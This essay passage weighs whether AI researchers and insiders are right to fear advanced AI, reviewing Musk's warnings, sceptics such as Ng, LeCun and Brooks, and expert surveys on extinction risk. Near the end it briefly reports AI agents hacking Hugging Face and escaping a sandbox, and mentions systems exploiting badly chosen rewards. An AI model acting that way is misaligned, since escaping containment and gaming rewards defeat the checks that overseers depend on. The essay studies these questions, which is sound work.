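Goldman thinks that a layperson's best evidence may be an expert's past record, because anybody can sometimes check later what only experts can judge today. His example is a prediction of an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130. Most people cannot test it now, but on the day anyone there will be able to check it by looking up. The claims of December 2026 will probably become checkable too, once the old encryption is out of use and the companies can publish, or when somebody else finds the same weaknesses. Nobody can wait to see whether a warning of extinction comes true, so outsiders have to judge the people who give such warnings by their smaller predictions. Musk's missed dates for dangerous AI and for self-driving cars are better evidence about his judgment than his closeness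 to the research.

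## AI researchers who disagreed with Musk, and the replies to them

Musk heard the case against his warnings early, from people who were building AI. On 19 November 2014, the same month as his deleted comment on Edge, Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, invited him to dinner at home in Palo Alto. Two leading researchers from Facebook's new AI laboratory and two other executives joined them, and the group tried to convince Musk that he was wrong. Yann LeCun, who led the laboratory, remembered Musk saying, "I genuinely believe this is dangerous," as Metz (2018) reports in *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the Feud Over Killer Robots*.

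Neither Musk nor Zuckerberg would talk about the dinner in detail, so we don't know which arguments failed. Musk evidently trusted LeCun's judgment of AI researchers, though not his view of where AI was heading, because a few weeks after the dinner he phoned LeCun to ask for the names of top researchers who could work on Tesla's self-driving cars.

Over the next six years, researchers and executives publicly explained why they disagreed with Musk. Some argued that the danger was small or distant. Others argued that he should stop talking about it, for reasons that could be good even if he was right.

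### Whether the people who build AI are worried

Two days after Musk's speech to the governors in July 2017, Rodney Brooks told an audience at MIT that the people giving such warnings "share a common thread: they don't work in artificial intelligence themselves". He said those who did knew how hard it was to get anything to work as a product. According to Axios' *Robotics experts dismiss Musk's call for AI regulation*, robotics executives from Toyota and Amazon sided with Brooks.

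In an interview that week, partly reprinted in the blog post *Rodney Brooks talking good sense about robots again*, Brooks gave the physicist Stephen Hawking and the astronomer Martin Rees as examples. Neither man built AI, but some people who did were worried, and Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist with a widely read blog, had listed them two years earlier. He had noticed that article after article quoted only Andrew Ng and LeCun on what "real" AI researchers thought.

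The Slate Star Codex post *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, from May 2015, names ten living researchers, as well as the computing pioneers Alan Turing and I. J. Good. To qualify, a person had to be a professor at a good university with many highly cited papers, or a respected scientist in industry. The list includes Stuart Russell, Shane Legg of DeepMind, and Richard Sutton, who co-wrote the most widely used textbook on reinforcement learning. David McAllester, whose work influenced the chess computer Deep Blue, thought that machines able to design better versions of themselves would create an "incredibly dangerous scenario".

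Alexander's list included people who had made strong statements about either extreme risk or a singularity in the near future, and some of them looked forward to the singularity. The roboticist Hans Moravec, for example, welcomed intelligent robots as humanity's evolutionary heirs, much as Larry Page did. The list shows that some serious AI researchers were worried, which is enough to refute Brooks's generalisation. But it has only ten names, so the worried researchers could still have been a small minority.

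In the comments, a reader, Harald K, objected that people who believe in superintelligence are more likely to go into AI. Alexander answered that a critic who dismisses worried researchers as biased can't also dismiss worried outsiders as ignorant, because that would leave nobody to trust. Another reader, Steve Johnson, replied that both groups could be untrustworthy, for different reasons. Johnson's logic is sound, but someone who accepts it can no longer settle the question by asking who is worried, and so can't use Brooks's objection either.

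Brooks had a better point about how hard the work is. After years of building robots, he knew a lot about failure that a spectator at a Go match wouldn't. When he visited DeepMind about three weeks before the interview, people there admitted that things could easily have gone very wrong with AlphaGo. This is a good reason to doubt that a program like AlphaGo is about to take over the world. It is less reassuring about accidents, which are more likely when even the builders can't be sure that a system will work.

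Other builders came to the opposite conclusion from their work. Andrew Davison, who is also on Alexander's list, develops robot vision at Imperial College London. He wrote that recent progress, especially in his own field, had made him take seriously the idea of superhuman AI within perhaps 20 or 30 years.

How difficult something was in 2017 is weak evidence of what will be possible in 2037. Brooks's interviewer raised this objection, saying Musk was warning that AI would become smart, not that it already was. Brooks responded by asking what behaviour Musk wanted to regulate, which is a fair question but doesn't answer the objection.

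### Overpopulation on Mars

Ng had built AI at Google and was chief scientist at Baidu, a Chinese search company, when a journalist asked him about Musk's fears in early 2015. He said he didn't work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason that he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. His full explanation, in Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, was that in hundreds of years people might have colonised Mars and pollution there might be killing them, but "it's just not productive to work on that right now". He makes the same point in *Chief Scientist at Baidu,Andrew Ng, Explains if Artificial Intelligence Is A Threat*: "We haven't even landed on the planet yet!"

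Ng had a technical reason for thinking human-level AI was far away. He noted that systems for translating English into Chinese had been trained on nearly all the parallel texts in the world, far more than anyone could read in a lifetime, but were still much worse than human translators who had seen a fraction of that. He concluded that people must learn in a very different way, and that human-level AI would need significantly different ideas.

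He was right that people need far less text, and they still need far less than today's language models do. But these models translate well, so a program didn't have to learn as people do to do the job. New ideas also arrived quickly. In 2017, researchers at Google published the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. In March of that year, Ng was still saying that sentient AI might take hundreds or thousands of years, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business (2017). But sentience is different from ability, and Musk's argument doesn't require AI to be sentient.

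The comparison with overpopulation on Mars has problems. A colony would fill up slowly enough for the colonists to see it happening and respond, but Musk feared a change too fast for that. Also, nobody was trying to overpopulate Mars, whereas DeepMind's founders had set out to build AGI. In *Andrew Ng dismisses UFAI concerns*, a forum discussion ("UFAI" means "unfriendly AI"), one commenter complained that Ng had chosen a problem on which early work is clearly not worthwhile. The dispute was over whether the same is true of AI.

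Oren Etzioni, who headed the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, combined Ng's objection with Brooks's. In March 2018, at a conference that Amazon organised in Palm Springs, Brooks debated Sam Harris, a neuroscientist and podcaster. Harris warned that the race to build AI might leave researchers too little time to make superintelligence safe. "This is something you have made up," Brooks answered. Etzioni then walked onto the stage and criticised Harris for three minutes, saying it made no sense to spend so much time worrying about superintelligence when AI systems were so limited. Metz quotes him as saying that this worry was "very much a fringe argument" among AI scientists, and reports his view that Musk's supporters were philosophers, social scientists and writers.

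Etzioni had polled researchers in 2016 to support this view. Allan Dafoe, who studied AI governance, and Russell replied in MIT Technology Review's *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* that Bostrom's book was influential because of its argument, which Etzioni hadn't addressed. That argument could be correct even if few researchers accepted it.

He was more moderate in *Why the Artificial Intelligence Community Doesn't Like Elon Musk*, where he told Carmichael that malevolent AI was "a reasonable thing to think about" on a scale of 50 or 100 years, and that he admired Bostrom's work. In 2015 he signed the same open letter on beneficial AI as Bostrom and Musk. To show how far off the danger was, he had offered $50,000 for a program that could pass part of an eighth-grade science test. More than 8,000 participants tried, and all failed. In 2019 a program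 from his own institute passed such a test.

Alexander argued that the two sides had much in common and disagreed mainly about when to start preparing. LeCun, perhaps the best-known sceptic, had said that even a very unlikely and distant AI uprising called for thought and precautionary measures. But he added, citing fellow researcher Yoshua Bengio, that "we have quite a bit of time". Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, whom headlines presented as another sceptic, thought that even a small chance of such a disaster justified some effort now. Alexander's description fits these two men and Etzioni. It fits Ng less well, since he saw nothing useful to do, and it doesn't fit Musk, who had given a deadline of five or ten years.

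Suppose dangerous AI is equally likely to arrive in any year of the next hundred, so that on average it is fifty years away, and that making it safe takes thirty years of work. If the work starts now, the AI has a 30 percent chance of arriving first. If the work starts in twenty years, the chance is 50 percent. Each year of delay adds one percentage point, even though the danger is probably decades away.

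Ng could reply that the early years of work would achieve nothing, because nobody knows yet what the dangerous systems will be like, so nothing would be lost by waiting. This is the strongest part of his case, but later events count somewhat against it. In 2016 Paul Christiano, Dario Amodei and others published "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", which described systems exploiting badly chosen rewards and causing side effects. Developers were still struggling with both problems in 2026, so the early researchers had found real problems long before powerful systems existed, though they hadn't solved them.

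Toby Walsh, a professor of AI in Sydney, called Musk alarmist in Discover's *Artificial Intelligence Experts Respond to Elon Musk's Dire Warning for U.S. Governors*. He saw no need for immediate attention because most of the 300 researchers he had surveyed thought that machines as smart as people were at least 50 years away. But he also said he wasn't too worried about superintelligence because a healthy research community was already working on the safeguards. That community wouldn't have existed if everyone had agreed with him that the problem could wait.

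### Whether the alarm itself does harm

During a live video Q&A on 23 July 2017, a viewer asked Zuckerberg about Musk's fears. Zuckerberg said he didn't understand people who "drum up these doomsday scenarios", and that in some ways he thought it was "pretty irresponsible". According to Metz, his reason was that panic at such an early stage could threaten the benefits of AI, such as self-driving cars and better health care.

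Two days later Musk replied on Twitter, "I've talked to Mark about this. His understanding of the subject is limited." When someone asked him to explain, he said he had discussed it in a forthcoming film, according to The Next Web's *Tesla CEO Elon Musk says Zuckerberg’s understanding of AI is ‘limited’* (2017). This became the most famous exchange in the dispute, although Musk offered no argument in it.

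Researchers had made Zuckerberg's point in more detail. LeCun wrote in 2013 that hype had "killed AI four times in the last five decades". He meant that people had promised too much, and that funding collapsed when the promises failed. Subbarao Kambhampati, the president of the field's main scientific association, said that "Mr. Musk's megaphone" was distorting public debate. In AI Business' *AI Scientists reaction to Elon Musk* (2017), he accepts that a few people should think about superintelligence, but says that most of the community was concerned about nearer and more realistic effects. Etzioni named two of these, jobs and weapons.

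Even Bostrom partly agreed with Musk's critics. He told Carmichael that beyond getting the problem noticed and funded, "the alarm is counterproductive", because it could alienate the AI researchers who would have to implement any safety measures. He admired Musk more for funding research than for speaking out.

Zuckerberg's objection depends on the danger being unlikely, but it gives no evidence for that, so he needed one of the other objections. If warnings delayed self-driving cars by a year and thousands of people died in crashes as a result, that would be terrible if the alarm was false, but still far less harm than extinction if the warnings prevented it.

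The harm that LeCun feared did not happen either. Investment in AI grew enormously after 2014. By 2018 DeepMind and OpenAI both had groups working on safety, and Dafoe told Metz that people could now discuss the risks of AI "without seeming like you are lost in science fiction". Musk may deserve some credit for that, though Bostrom's book and the success of AlphaGo probably helped too.

Demis Hassabis thought both Musk and Zuckerberg were extreme. He had given Musk the idea that AI was dangerous. But in 2015 he and his co-founders wrote, in an essay that MIRI excerpts, that the reality was "not so extreme" as the doomsday images in the media. In 2018 he said the threat had not yet arrived and things would get serious "in the decades to come". He wanted researchers to use the "downtime" to prepare. This position is compatible with all of Ng's doubts about the date.

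### Whether Musk understood the field

In May 2020 CNBC reported that several AI researchers, speaking anonymously, disliked how Musk talked about AI. One executive complained that Musk swung between worrying about the technology and hyping AGI. Jerome Pesenti, the head of AI at Facebook, then said on Twitter that many people in the field would happily criticise Musk in public. He wrote that Musk "has no idea what he is talking about" on AI, that there was "no such thing as AGI", and that "we are nowhere near matching human intelligence". Musk replied, "Facebook sucks." Smith (2020), in *Elon Musk tweets 'Facebook sucks' at company's Head of AI after criticism*, adds that LeCun agreed with Pesenti.

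Pesenti had some grounds for his opinion of Musk, who had told an audience in 2018 that AlphaZero could read the rules of a game. But Musk had taken his main argument, about misspecified objectives, from Bostrom. Russell, who did understand the field, made much the same argument. It would be just as strong even if Musk had misunderstood everything he saw at DeepMind.

In a tweet that The Next Web reproduces, Pesenti also called AGI "a meaningless concept" and said that talk of machines taking over distracted people from real problems such as fairness. People do use the term loosely, and human intelligence is not fully general either, but a system that could plan, write software and persuade people better than any human would be worth worrying about whatever anyone called it. Pesenti also seems to have thought that "matching human intelligence" meant something, since he said it was far away.

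Two weeks after Pesenti's tweet, OpenAI described GPT-3, a language model that could attempt many tasks after seeing a few written examples, without separate training for each. GPT-3 was nowhere near human intelligence, so Pesenti was right about 2020, but it was an early sign that one system could do many kinds of work.

### Who had changed their minds by 2026

LeCun, Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, for their work on deep learning. In 2015 LeCun cited Bengio in support of the view that there was plenty of time. By October 2026, LeCun was the only one of the three who was not deeply concerned, according to *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026).

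The other two publicly changed their minds in 2023, soon after the release of ChatGPT. Hinton left Google that May to speak freely. He said he had thought machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer thought so. He had also come to suspect that computers might learn better than brains, partly because many copies of a model can share what each has learned, which people can do only slowly by talking. In July, Bengio told a US Senate committee that human-level AI, which he had once expected to take decades or even centuries, might be only years away.

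Both men had therefore given up the belief that made LeCun's 2015 position comfortable. They had helped invent these methods, so nobody could object that they didn't work in AI. Their reasons were also public, and anyone could use the chatbots that had surprised them. But LeCun had seen the same chatbots and didn't change his mind.

In May 2023, Hassabis joined Hinton and Bengio in signing a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Zuckerberg's position also shifted somewhat. In July 2025 he announced that Meta, Facebook's parent company, was working towards superintelligence, and wrote that this would raise new safety concerns.

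In September 2026 the loudest warnings came from inside AI companies. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic on September 8 and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, then put the chance that AI would cause human extinction within ten years at more than 10 percent (Franzen, 2026, *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*). Christiano said he saw a meaningful risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term" (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*).

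Michael I. Jordan, a machine learning pioneer who taught at Berkeley, made an updated version of Brooks's objection. He told Cerf (2026), in *Michael I. Jordan on AI*, that many of the worried young people at these companies "aren't really engineers", that they came from philosophy and the humanities, and that they had never developed real products for real people. That may be true of some of them, but it isn't true of Hinton or Bengio, who were building neural networks before those young people were born.

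Ng hadn't changed his view either. In September 2026 he called the warnings "much more science fiction than science" and said the industry was stoking fear to win publicity and shape regulation. Constantin (2026), in *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction*, notes that Ng had said much the same to a US Senate forum in December 2023, when he put the chance of AI causing human extinction at about one in 10 million over a century. If that risk is spread evenly, it is one in 100 million per decade, so Hubinger's estimate is more than ten million times higher. Ng's figure leaves almost no room for a mistake about how fast AI will improve, and he had already made such a mistake about translation. Hubinger's estimate also needs a good deal of support, since nothing like an AI-caused extinction has ever happened.

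LeCun had left Meta and founded a company, AMI Labs, to develop a different kind of AI. He told Forlini that he had "zero concerns" about the year's incidents, which included OpenAI agents hacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He blamed people for building "leaky and horribly designed" sandboxes, the closed environments that are supposed to contain a system during testing. "Those agents are doing exactly what they've been asked to do," he said. He meant this to be reassuring, but it is close to Russell's fear that a system will do what people asked for and not what they wanted. LeCun's stronger point is that better engineering could have prevented these incidents, but developers would have had to do that engineering before they ran the systems, and they did not.

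*얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (박, 2026) reports that he gave another reason in Seoul later that month. He said that AI develops gradually in many fields, so no superhuman system will suddenly appear and rule humanity. He also said that current AI only replays knowledge that people have already gathered, except in mathematics and software development. The exception matters because AI is software. If systems can do original work in software development, they may be able to speed up their own development, and then progress might not stay gradual.

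Etzioni still disagreed with those he called "doomers", but he had changed his mind about regulation. In 2017 he had argued against a new regulator for AI. In October 2026 he described a debate with Max Tegmark, an MIT professor and one of the best-known people warning about AI (Etzioni 2026, *Etzioni on AI*). They disagreed about whether an OpenAI system's escape from its sandbox that summer was rogue AI or human error, but agreed that companies could not be left to regulate themselves and that AI systems should get only the access they need.

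Brooks had changed his view least. In a 2025 interview, excerpted in the blog post *best thing i read this week* (2025), he said that AGI might still be 300 years away because researchers were "dealing in the wrong kind of stuff". He compared them to Isaac Newton, who tried to turn other metals into gold by chemistry. Newton was bound to fail because making gold requires changing the nucleus, which nobody then knew existed. *The Myth Buster*, a page on his company's website, includes his complaint that language models "don't know what's true" and only know which words go together.

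Today's methods may stop short of AGI in this way. But Newton's experiments never produced any gold, while language models already do some of the work that Brooks's critics expected from AGI, including original mathematics, and they do more of it each year. It would be surprising for them to get this far if they were the wrong kind of system for reaching AGI. Brooks's comparison also concerns only when AGI will arrive, so it gives no reason to think that AGI would be safe if it came sooner.

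## What surveys show about who worries

Surveys can show what share of AI researchers worry, and whether that share is higher among people closer to the research. But they measure closeness in different ways, such as by citations, recent papers, employer, or knowledge of AI safety. None has separate results for investors or board members, the kind of insider Musk was.

### The polls of Musk's day

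In 2012 and 2013 the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Vincent Müller asked several groups of experts when machines would be able to do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, first published in 2016, reports the results. The most quoted answers came from a survey of the 100 most-cited living AI scientists, 29 of whom replied. Assuming that nothing seriously disrupted science, they gave median estimates of a 10 percent chance of such machines by 2024, 50 percent by 2050 and 90 percent by 2070.

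MIRI cited these figures in its reply to the Edge essays as evidence that AI scientists mostly expected AGI in the second half of the century. Musk's ten-year deadline fell in 2024, and the typical eminent scientist thought AGI was possible but unlikely by then.

Müller and Bostrom also asked how human-level machines would affect humanity in the long run. On average, the top-cited scientists gave an 8 percent chance of an existential catastrophe, and people who had attended conferences on AGI gave 24 percent. The conference-goers were less eminent, but they had chosen to spend their time on general AI.

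Oren Etzioni thought Bostrom had relied on the wrong people. In March 2016 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society, sent a survey on his behalf to its 193 fellows, most of them senior scientists. The survey gave Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked when we would achieve it. Of the 80 who answered (41 percent), none chose the next 10 years, 7.5 percent chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5 percent chose more than 25 years, and 25 percent chose never. Etzioni added the last two figures and wrote in MIT Technology Review that, for 92.5 percent of the fellows, superintelligence was beyond the foreseeable horizon. The headline said the experts did not think superintelligent AI was a threat to humanity.

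Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Etzioni had asked about dates, not threats. Russell was one of the fellows who had answered "more than 25 years". He and Dafoe added that more than half of the people in Bostrom's poll saw at least a 15 percent chance that human-level AI would turn out badly for humanity.

They were right about the headline, because Etzioni's 92.5 percent would have included someone who expected superintelligence in 2050 and expected it to kill everyone. But his poll is evidence against Musk's dates, since none of the 80 fellows expected superintelligence within ten years.

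Later in 2016, Katja Grace, who leads a research project called AI Impacts, and her colleagues asked researchers when advanced AI might arrive and how dangerous it might be. They wrote to 1,634 people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, and 352 (about 21 percent) answered. The median answers were a 50 percent chance that within 45 years machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, and a 5 percent chance that the long-run result would be extremely bad, such as human extinction. The researchers also quoted Russell's argument about the variables that an objective leaves out. About 70 percent of respondents thought the problem it described was at least moderately important, but most thought that working on it at the time was less valuable than working on other problems in the field. LeCun and Etzioni had said much the same in public.

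### How much depends on the question

Grace and her colleagues repeated the survey in the autumn of 2023, after the release of ChatGPT. They invited about 20,000 researchers who had published in six leading conferences and journals, and 2,778 (about 14 percent) answered. In one question, they asked for the probability of AI "causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), 1,321 people answered it, with a median of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent. The mean is much higher than the median because a minority gave very high probabilities.

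Other respondents got a version that specified the cause as people's inability to control advanced AI. Their median was 10 percent, higher than the median for the general version. The two medians can't both be right, because losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction.

The dates are just as sensitive to how the question is worded. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) gives the 2023 median for human-level AI as 2047, 13 years earlier than in a similar survey a year before. But when Grace's team asked when machines could take over every occupation, instead of every task, the median was 2116. An occupation is a bundle of tasks, so the two dates should be close.

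The format of the answer made a far bigger difference in another 2023 survey, by the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies predictions. People who gave the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage had a median of 5 percent. When the institute asked for a "1 in X" chance instead, the median was about 750,000 times lower. People easily think of "one in a million", but few would think to write it as 0.0001 percent. So a researcher's "5 percent" may mean little more than "unlikely but possible". Differences between groups are more trustworthy than the numbers themselves, provided the groups answered the same question.

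### Researchers and the public

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey that did not ask for any probabilities. In the summer of 2024, the researchers emailed 99,516 people who had published AI papers and asked, among other things, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The reported response rate of 7.6 percent counts everyone who started the survey; the 4,260 people in the final data are 4.3 percent of those invited. Only 3.4 percent of the written answers mentioned existential risk. The most common worry was malicious use, at 10.6 percent, followed by misuse, misinformation and job losses.

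O'Donovan and colleagues see this as a corrective to the attention that extinction gets, but it doesn't contradict Grace's results. A researcher who thinks extinction has a 5 percent chance and widespread misinformation is nearly certain could easily name misinformation instead. The 3.4 percent also leaves out related answers. Another 4 percent named the alignment and control of AI, 2 percent named superintelligent or sentient systems, and 1 percent named human disempowerment. Adding these to the 3.4 percent gives about 10 percent at most, since one answer could count under several headings. That is still a minority, but about as many named malicious use.

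On general questions, researchers are much more optimistic about AI than the public. In the same survey, 9 percent of them thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits, compared with 28 percent of people in an earlier British national survey. The Pew Research Center found that 56 percent of AI experts and 17 percent of the American public took a favourable view of AI's long-term impact. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026), which compares its results with Pew's, reported lower figures for both groups, 33 percent of practitioners and 10 percent of the public.

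In surveys, AI experts have expected both more good and more harm from AI than the public has. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly questions a panel of AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record in forecasting tournaments. In the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, from the spring of 2026, 57.5 percent of the experts expected AI to be good for the United States over the next 20 years, against 42 percent of the public. Yet in the next round, described in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gave a 62 percent chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage. The public's figure was 35 percent. In an earlier study that O'Donovan and colleagues summarise, about 41 percent of AI scientists saw both high risks and high benefits, roughly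 twice the share of the public.

The public can sound far more frightened than that. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) cites a YouGov poll from October 2025 in which 53 percent of 1,770 American adults said AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity. If they meant this literally, most Americans would consider the end of humanity more likely than the institute's public panel considers a disaster with 50 deaths. The two samples differ, but a likelier explanation is that people who answer "somewhat likely" are expressing unease rather than estimating a probability.

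O'Donovan and colleagues also conclude that the people closest to the technology are more uncertain about it than others, as sociologists have found in other fields. Their data provide little support for this. When asked how companies should be allowed to use training data, 25 percent of the public answered "don't know", compared with 5 percent of the researchers.

### Laboratory staff and academics

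Musk was talking about a few laboratories, and most people in these surveys don't work in one. In O'Donovan's sample, 77 percent worked at universities or research organisations. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that the share who named existential risk was about the same in universities and in industry. Industry researchers were more likely to say the public worries too much. But "industry" covers every company whose staff publish AI papers, so a worried group at the frontier laboratories might not show up in the average.

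The most direct comparison comes from *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026), which reports interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025, including seven at frontier companies, four who had left such companies, and nine academics. The interviewers asked whether AI would take over AI research, with each system helping to build a better one. Twenty researchers called this one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Most of the researchers from frontier companies saw a fairly clear path to it through steady improvement, while the academics more often expected major obstacles. Those who showed little concern were mostly academics.

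One laboratory veteran thought the difference came from "first-person experience of how fast things have gone". People inside the laboratories remember what the systems were like two and four years ago, and which objections turned out to be false. This is a better version of the insider argument than any Musk gave, because it includes what insiders have seen and why it should change their minds. But like AlphaGo's victories, what they have seen is evidence of fast progress more than of danger.

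Each side also gave a reason to discount the other's view. Sceptics said that laboratories exaggerate because they depend on investors. Laboratory staff said that academics who talk about such things risk their funding, and one interviewee said they could be "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Several also said that "deep believers" tend to leave universities for the laboratories. If so, part of the gap existed before those people joined the laboratories.

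These interviews can't be used to estimate what proportion of either group is worried, because Field and colleagues invited 182 people, deliberately looked for varied opinions, and found ten of the 25 participants through recommendations and their own contacts, some of them from a training programme in AI safety. The reasons people gave are more valuable than the counts. Still, half of the 20 who gave a clear answer expected companies to keep AI systems capable of AI research for internal use, which suggests that closeness will matter more in future.

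Far more laboratory employees have signed a petition. Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026) reports on a July 2026 statement that asked the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that ever became necessary. The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it* later put the number of signatures at roughly 1,400. The signatures show that concern inside the companies extends beyond the few people who resign in public. They don't show how common it is, because these companies employ many more people, and those who didn't sign may have been unworried, afraid of a manager or away. The statement was also easy to sign because it didn't call for a slowdown now.

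In *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, Sandle (2026) reports a stronger result from a survey that November, in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned wanted to slow or stop frontier development. That is an opinion about policy, which people could hold because they worry about jobs, concentrated power or extinction.

Some people who work far from AI laboratories also worry about AI. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, surveyed 111 national security practitioners and policymakers. IST's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* reports that most of them expected systems like AGI within a few years, and that a sizeable minority feared losing control of such systems. They answered before the latest security incidents, as IST's *Safety Takes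 a Back Seat* points out, so those incidents didn't cause the fear.

### Specialists and good forecasters

Knowing a field and being good at predicting it are different skills, and the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament compared people with each. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the tournament from June to October 2022. In it, 80 specialists in AI and other dangers and 89 superforecasters estimated the chances of various catastrophes and tried to persuade one another. The median specialist gave a 3 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38 percent. Months of argument hardly narrowed the gap. Individuals differed even more than the groups did, with the middle 90 percent of answers ranging from about one in a million to 37 percent.

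The superforecasters had the better record and less attachment to the subject, but their record was on questions about the next few months or years, mostly in politics and economics. They did badly on the part of the tournament that people can now check. They expected AI to reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the specialists expected it in 2030. It happened in the summer of 2025, so both groups underestimated the pace, but the specialists did so by less. That supports Musk's claim that outsiders underestimate how fast AI is moving, but it doesn't show who is right about extinction. The institute found no clear link between participants' accuracy on the early questions and how worried they were about the distant ones.

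By the institute's spring 2026 survey, superforecasters no longer expected AGI later than experts did. They expected it by 2047 and the experts by 2050, and they thought a major accident more likely than the experts did. Among people who had also answered nine months earlier, superforecasters had raised their estimate of AI's eventual impact about twice as much as experts had. Both groups may still be underestimating the pace of progress. They expected that by the end of 2026 the best model would complete tasks of about three and a half hours with 80 percent success, as measured by METR. METR published a result of three hours and six minutes while the survey was still open.

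The same panel's estimates of the danger depend heavily on how fast AI progresses. The median expert puts the chance that AI will kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 2 percent if progress is slow until 2030, and at 10 percent if it is rapid. Experts could therefore disagree about the risk simply because they expect AI to progress at different speeds.

Not all of these "experts" are insiders, however. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025), only 120 of the 277 experts were computer scientists or people in industry, and the others were economists and think-tank staff. The meaning of "catastrophe" also varies between expert panels. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports that 272 experts gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk at least a 10 percent chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years. The 24 include discrimination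 and fraud, so these experts presumably did not take "catastrophic" to mean the death of a tenth of humanity.

People who worry about AI can still forecast its progress well. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* checks the predictions of a group of mostly junior AI professionals, three-quarters of whom thought there was more than a 10 percent chance that human-level AI would lead to something as bad as extinction. Their median forecasts for tests related to AI research were mostly accurate. Critics who attribute fear of AI to hype would have expected those forecasts to be too high.

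### People who know the safety arguments

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, measured closeness as familiarity with safety research rather than access. He emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors at a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 (about 10 percent) answered. He asked how well they knew various ideas from safety research and how much they agreed with nine statements about AI.

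Seventy-seven percent of respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 63 percent had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name. People who knew the safety ideas were more worried. Of those familiar with "scalable oversight" (ways to supervise systems more capable than their supervisors), 15 percent agreed that we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41 percent of the rest.

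Field suggests that much scepticism comes from not knowing the arguments. This would be a kinder explanation for some experts' calm than pride, which was Musk's explanation, and it would give outsiders some reason to discount that calm. But the link is weak. Knowing about instrumental convergence correlated at −0.23 with thinking that the risks are overstated, so it accounts for only about 5 percent of the variation in that opinion. Causation could also run the other way, since people who are already worried have a reason to read about safety.

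Field tested this in a small experiment. He randomly gave each participant one of four short texts, including Russell's comment on Lanier's essay and a news article that didn't mention existential risk. Participants liked Russell's text best, but none of the texts changed opinions by an amount Field could distinguish from chance. Only 87 people reached the last part of the survey, and a few minutes' reading doesn't make someone familiar with a literature. Still, if ignorance were the main obstacle, a clear statement of the argument by a famous computer scientist should have had some effect.

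His results also distinguish knowledge of safety from knowledge of AI. Safety researchers were slightly less familiar with technical machine-learning ideas than the other respondents. On a scale from 1 to 5, their agreement that catastrophic risks are overstated averaged 1.57, compared with 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for people in industry. If working on AI products made people afraid, people in industry should have agreed less. But the survey included only about 18 people from industry and about ten safety researchers, most of whom came from the fellowship programme that Field was in.

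Other surveys have asked people who work on these risks. *Predict responses to the "existential risk from AI" survey* describes a 2021 questionnaire sent to about 117 people who worked on long-term AI issues, including some at OpenAI and DeepMind, of whom 44 answered. The table compares their median with those of other groups. The questions differ, so only large gaps between the medians are informative.

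| Who answered | What they have in common | What they estimated | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | A good forecasting record | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.38% |
| Specialists in the same tournament | Expertise in AI or another danger | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 3% |
| Machine-learning authors, 2023 | A recent paper | Extinction or disempowerment from AI, no deadline | 5% |
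| Attendees at a summit on existential risk, 2026 | Leading roles in that field | Extinction or disempowerment by 2100 | 25% |
| People working on long-term AI issues, 2021 | A job concerned with the risk | A much worse future because AI did not do what its users intended | 30% |
| Audience at a Harvard event on AI extinction | Interest in the subject | Nearly the same question as the 2023 authors | 40–60% |

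The Harvard audience gave the highest estimate, though it had less access to frontier research than any other group in the table except perhaps the superforecasters. The machine-learning authors knew far more about how the systems work than people who came to hear a talk. The groups further down the table had more strongly chosen to concern themselves with the danger.

### Who joins, who answers and who gets paid

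Selection of this kind can produce a large gap in surveys between safety researchers and other machine-learning graduates, even if nobody's work changes how worried they are. Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 graduates are very worried about AI, and that half of them go into safety research but only 2 percent of the others do. The safety field then gets 50 very worried people and 18 others, so about 74 percent of it is very worried. Among the graduates who went elsewhere, the figure is about 5 percent.

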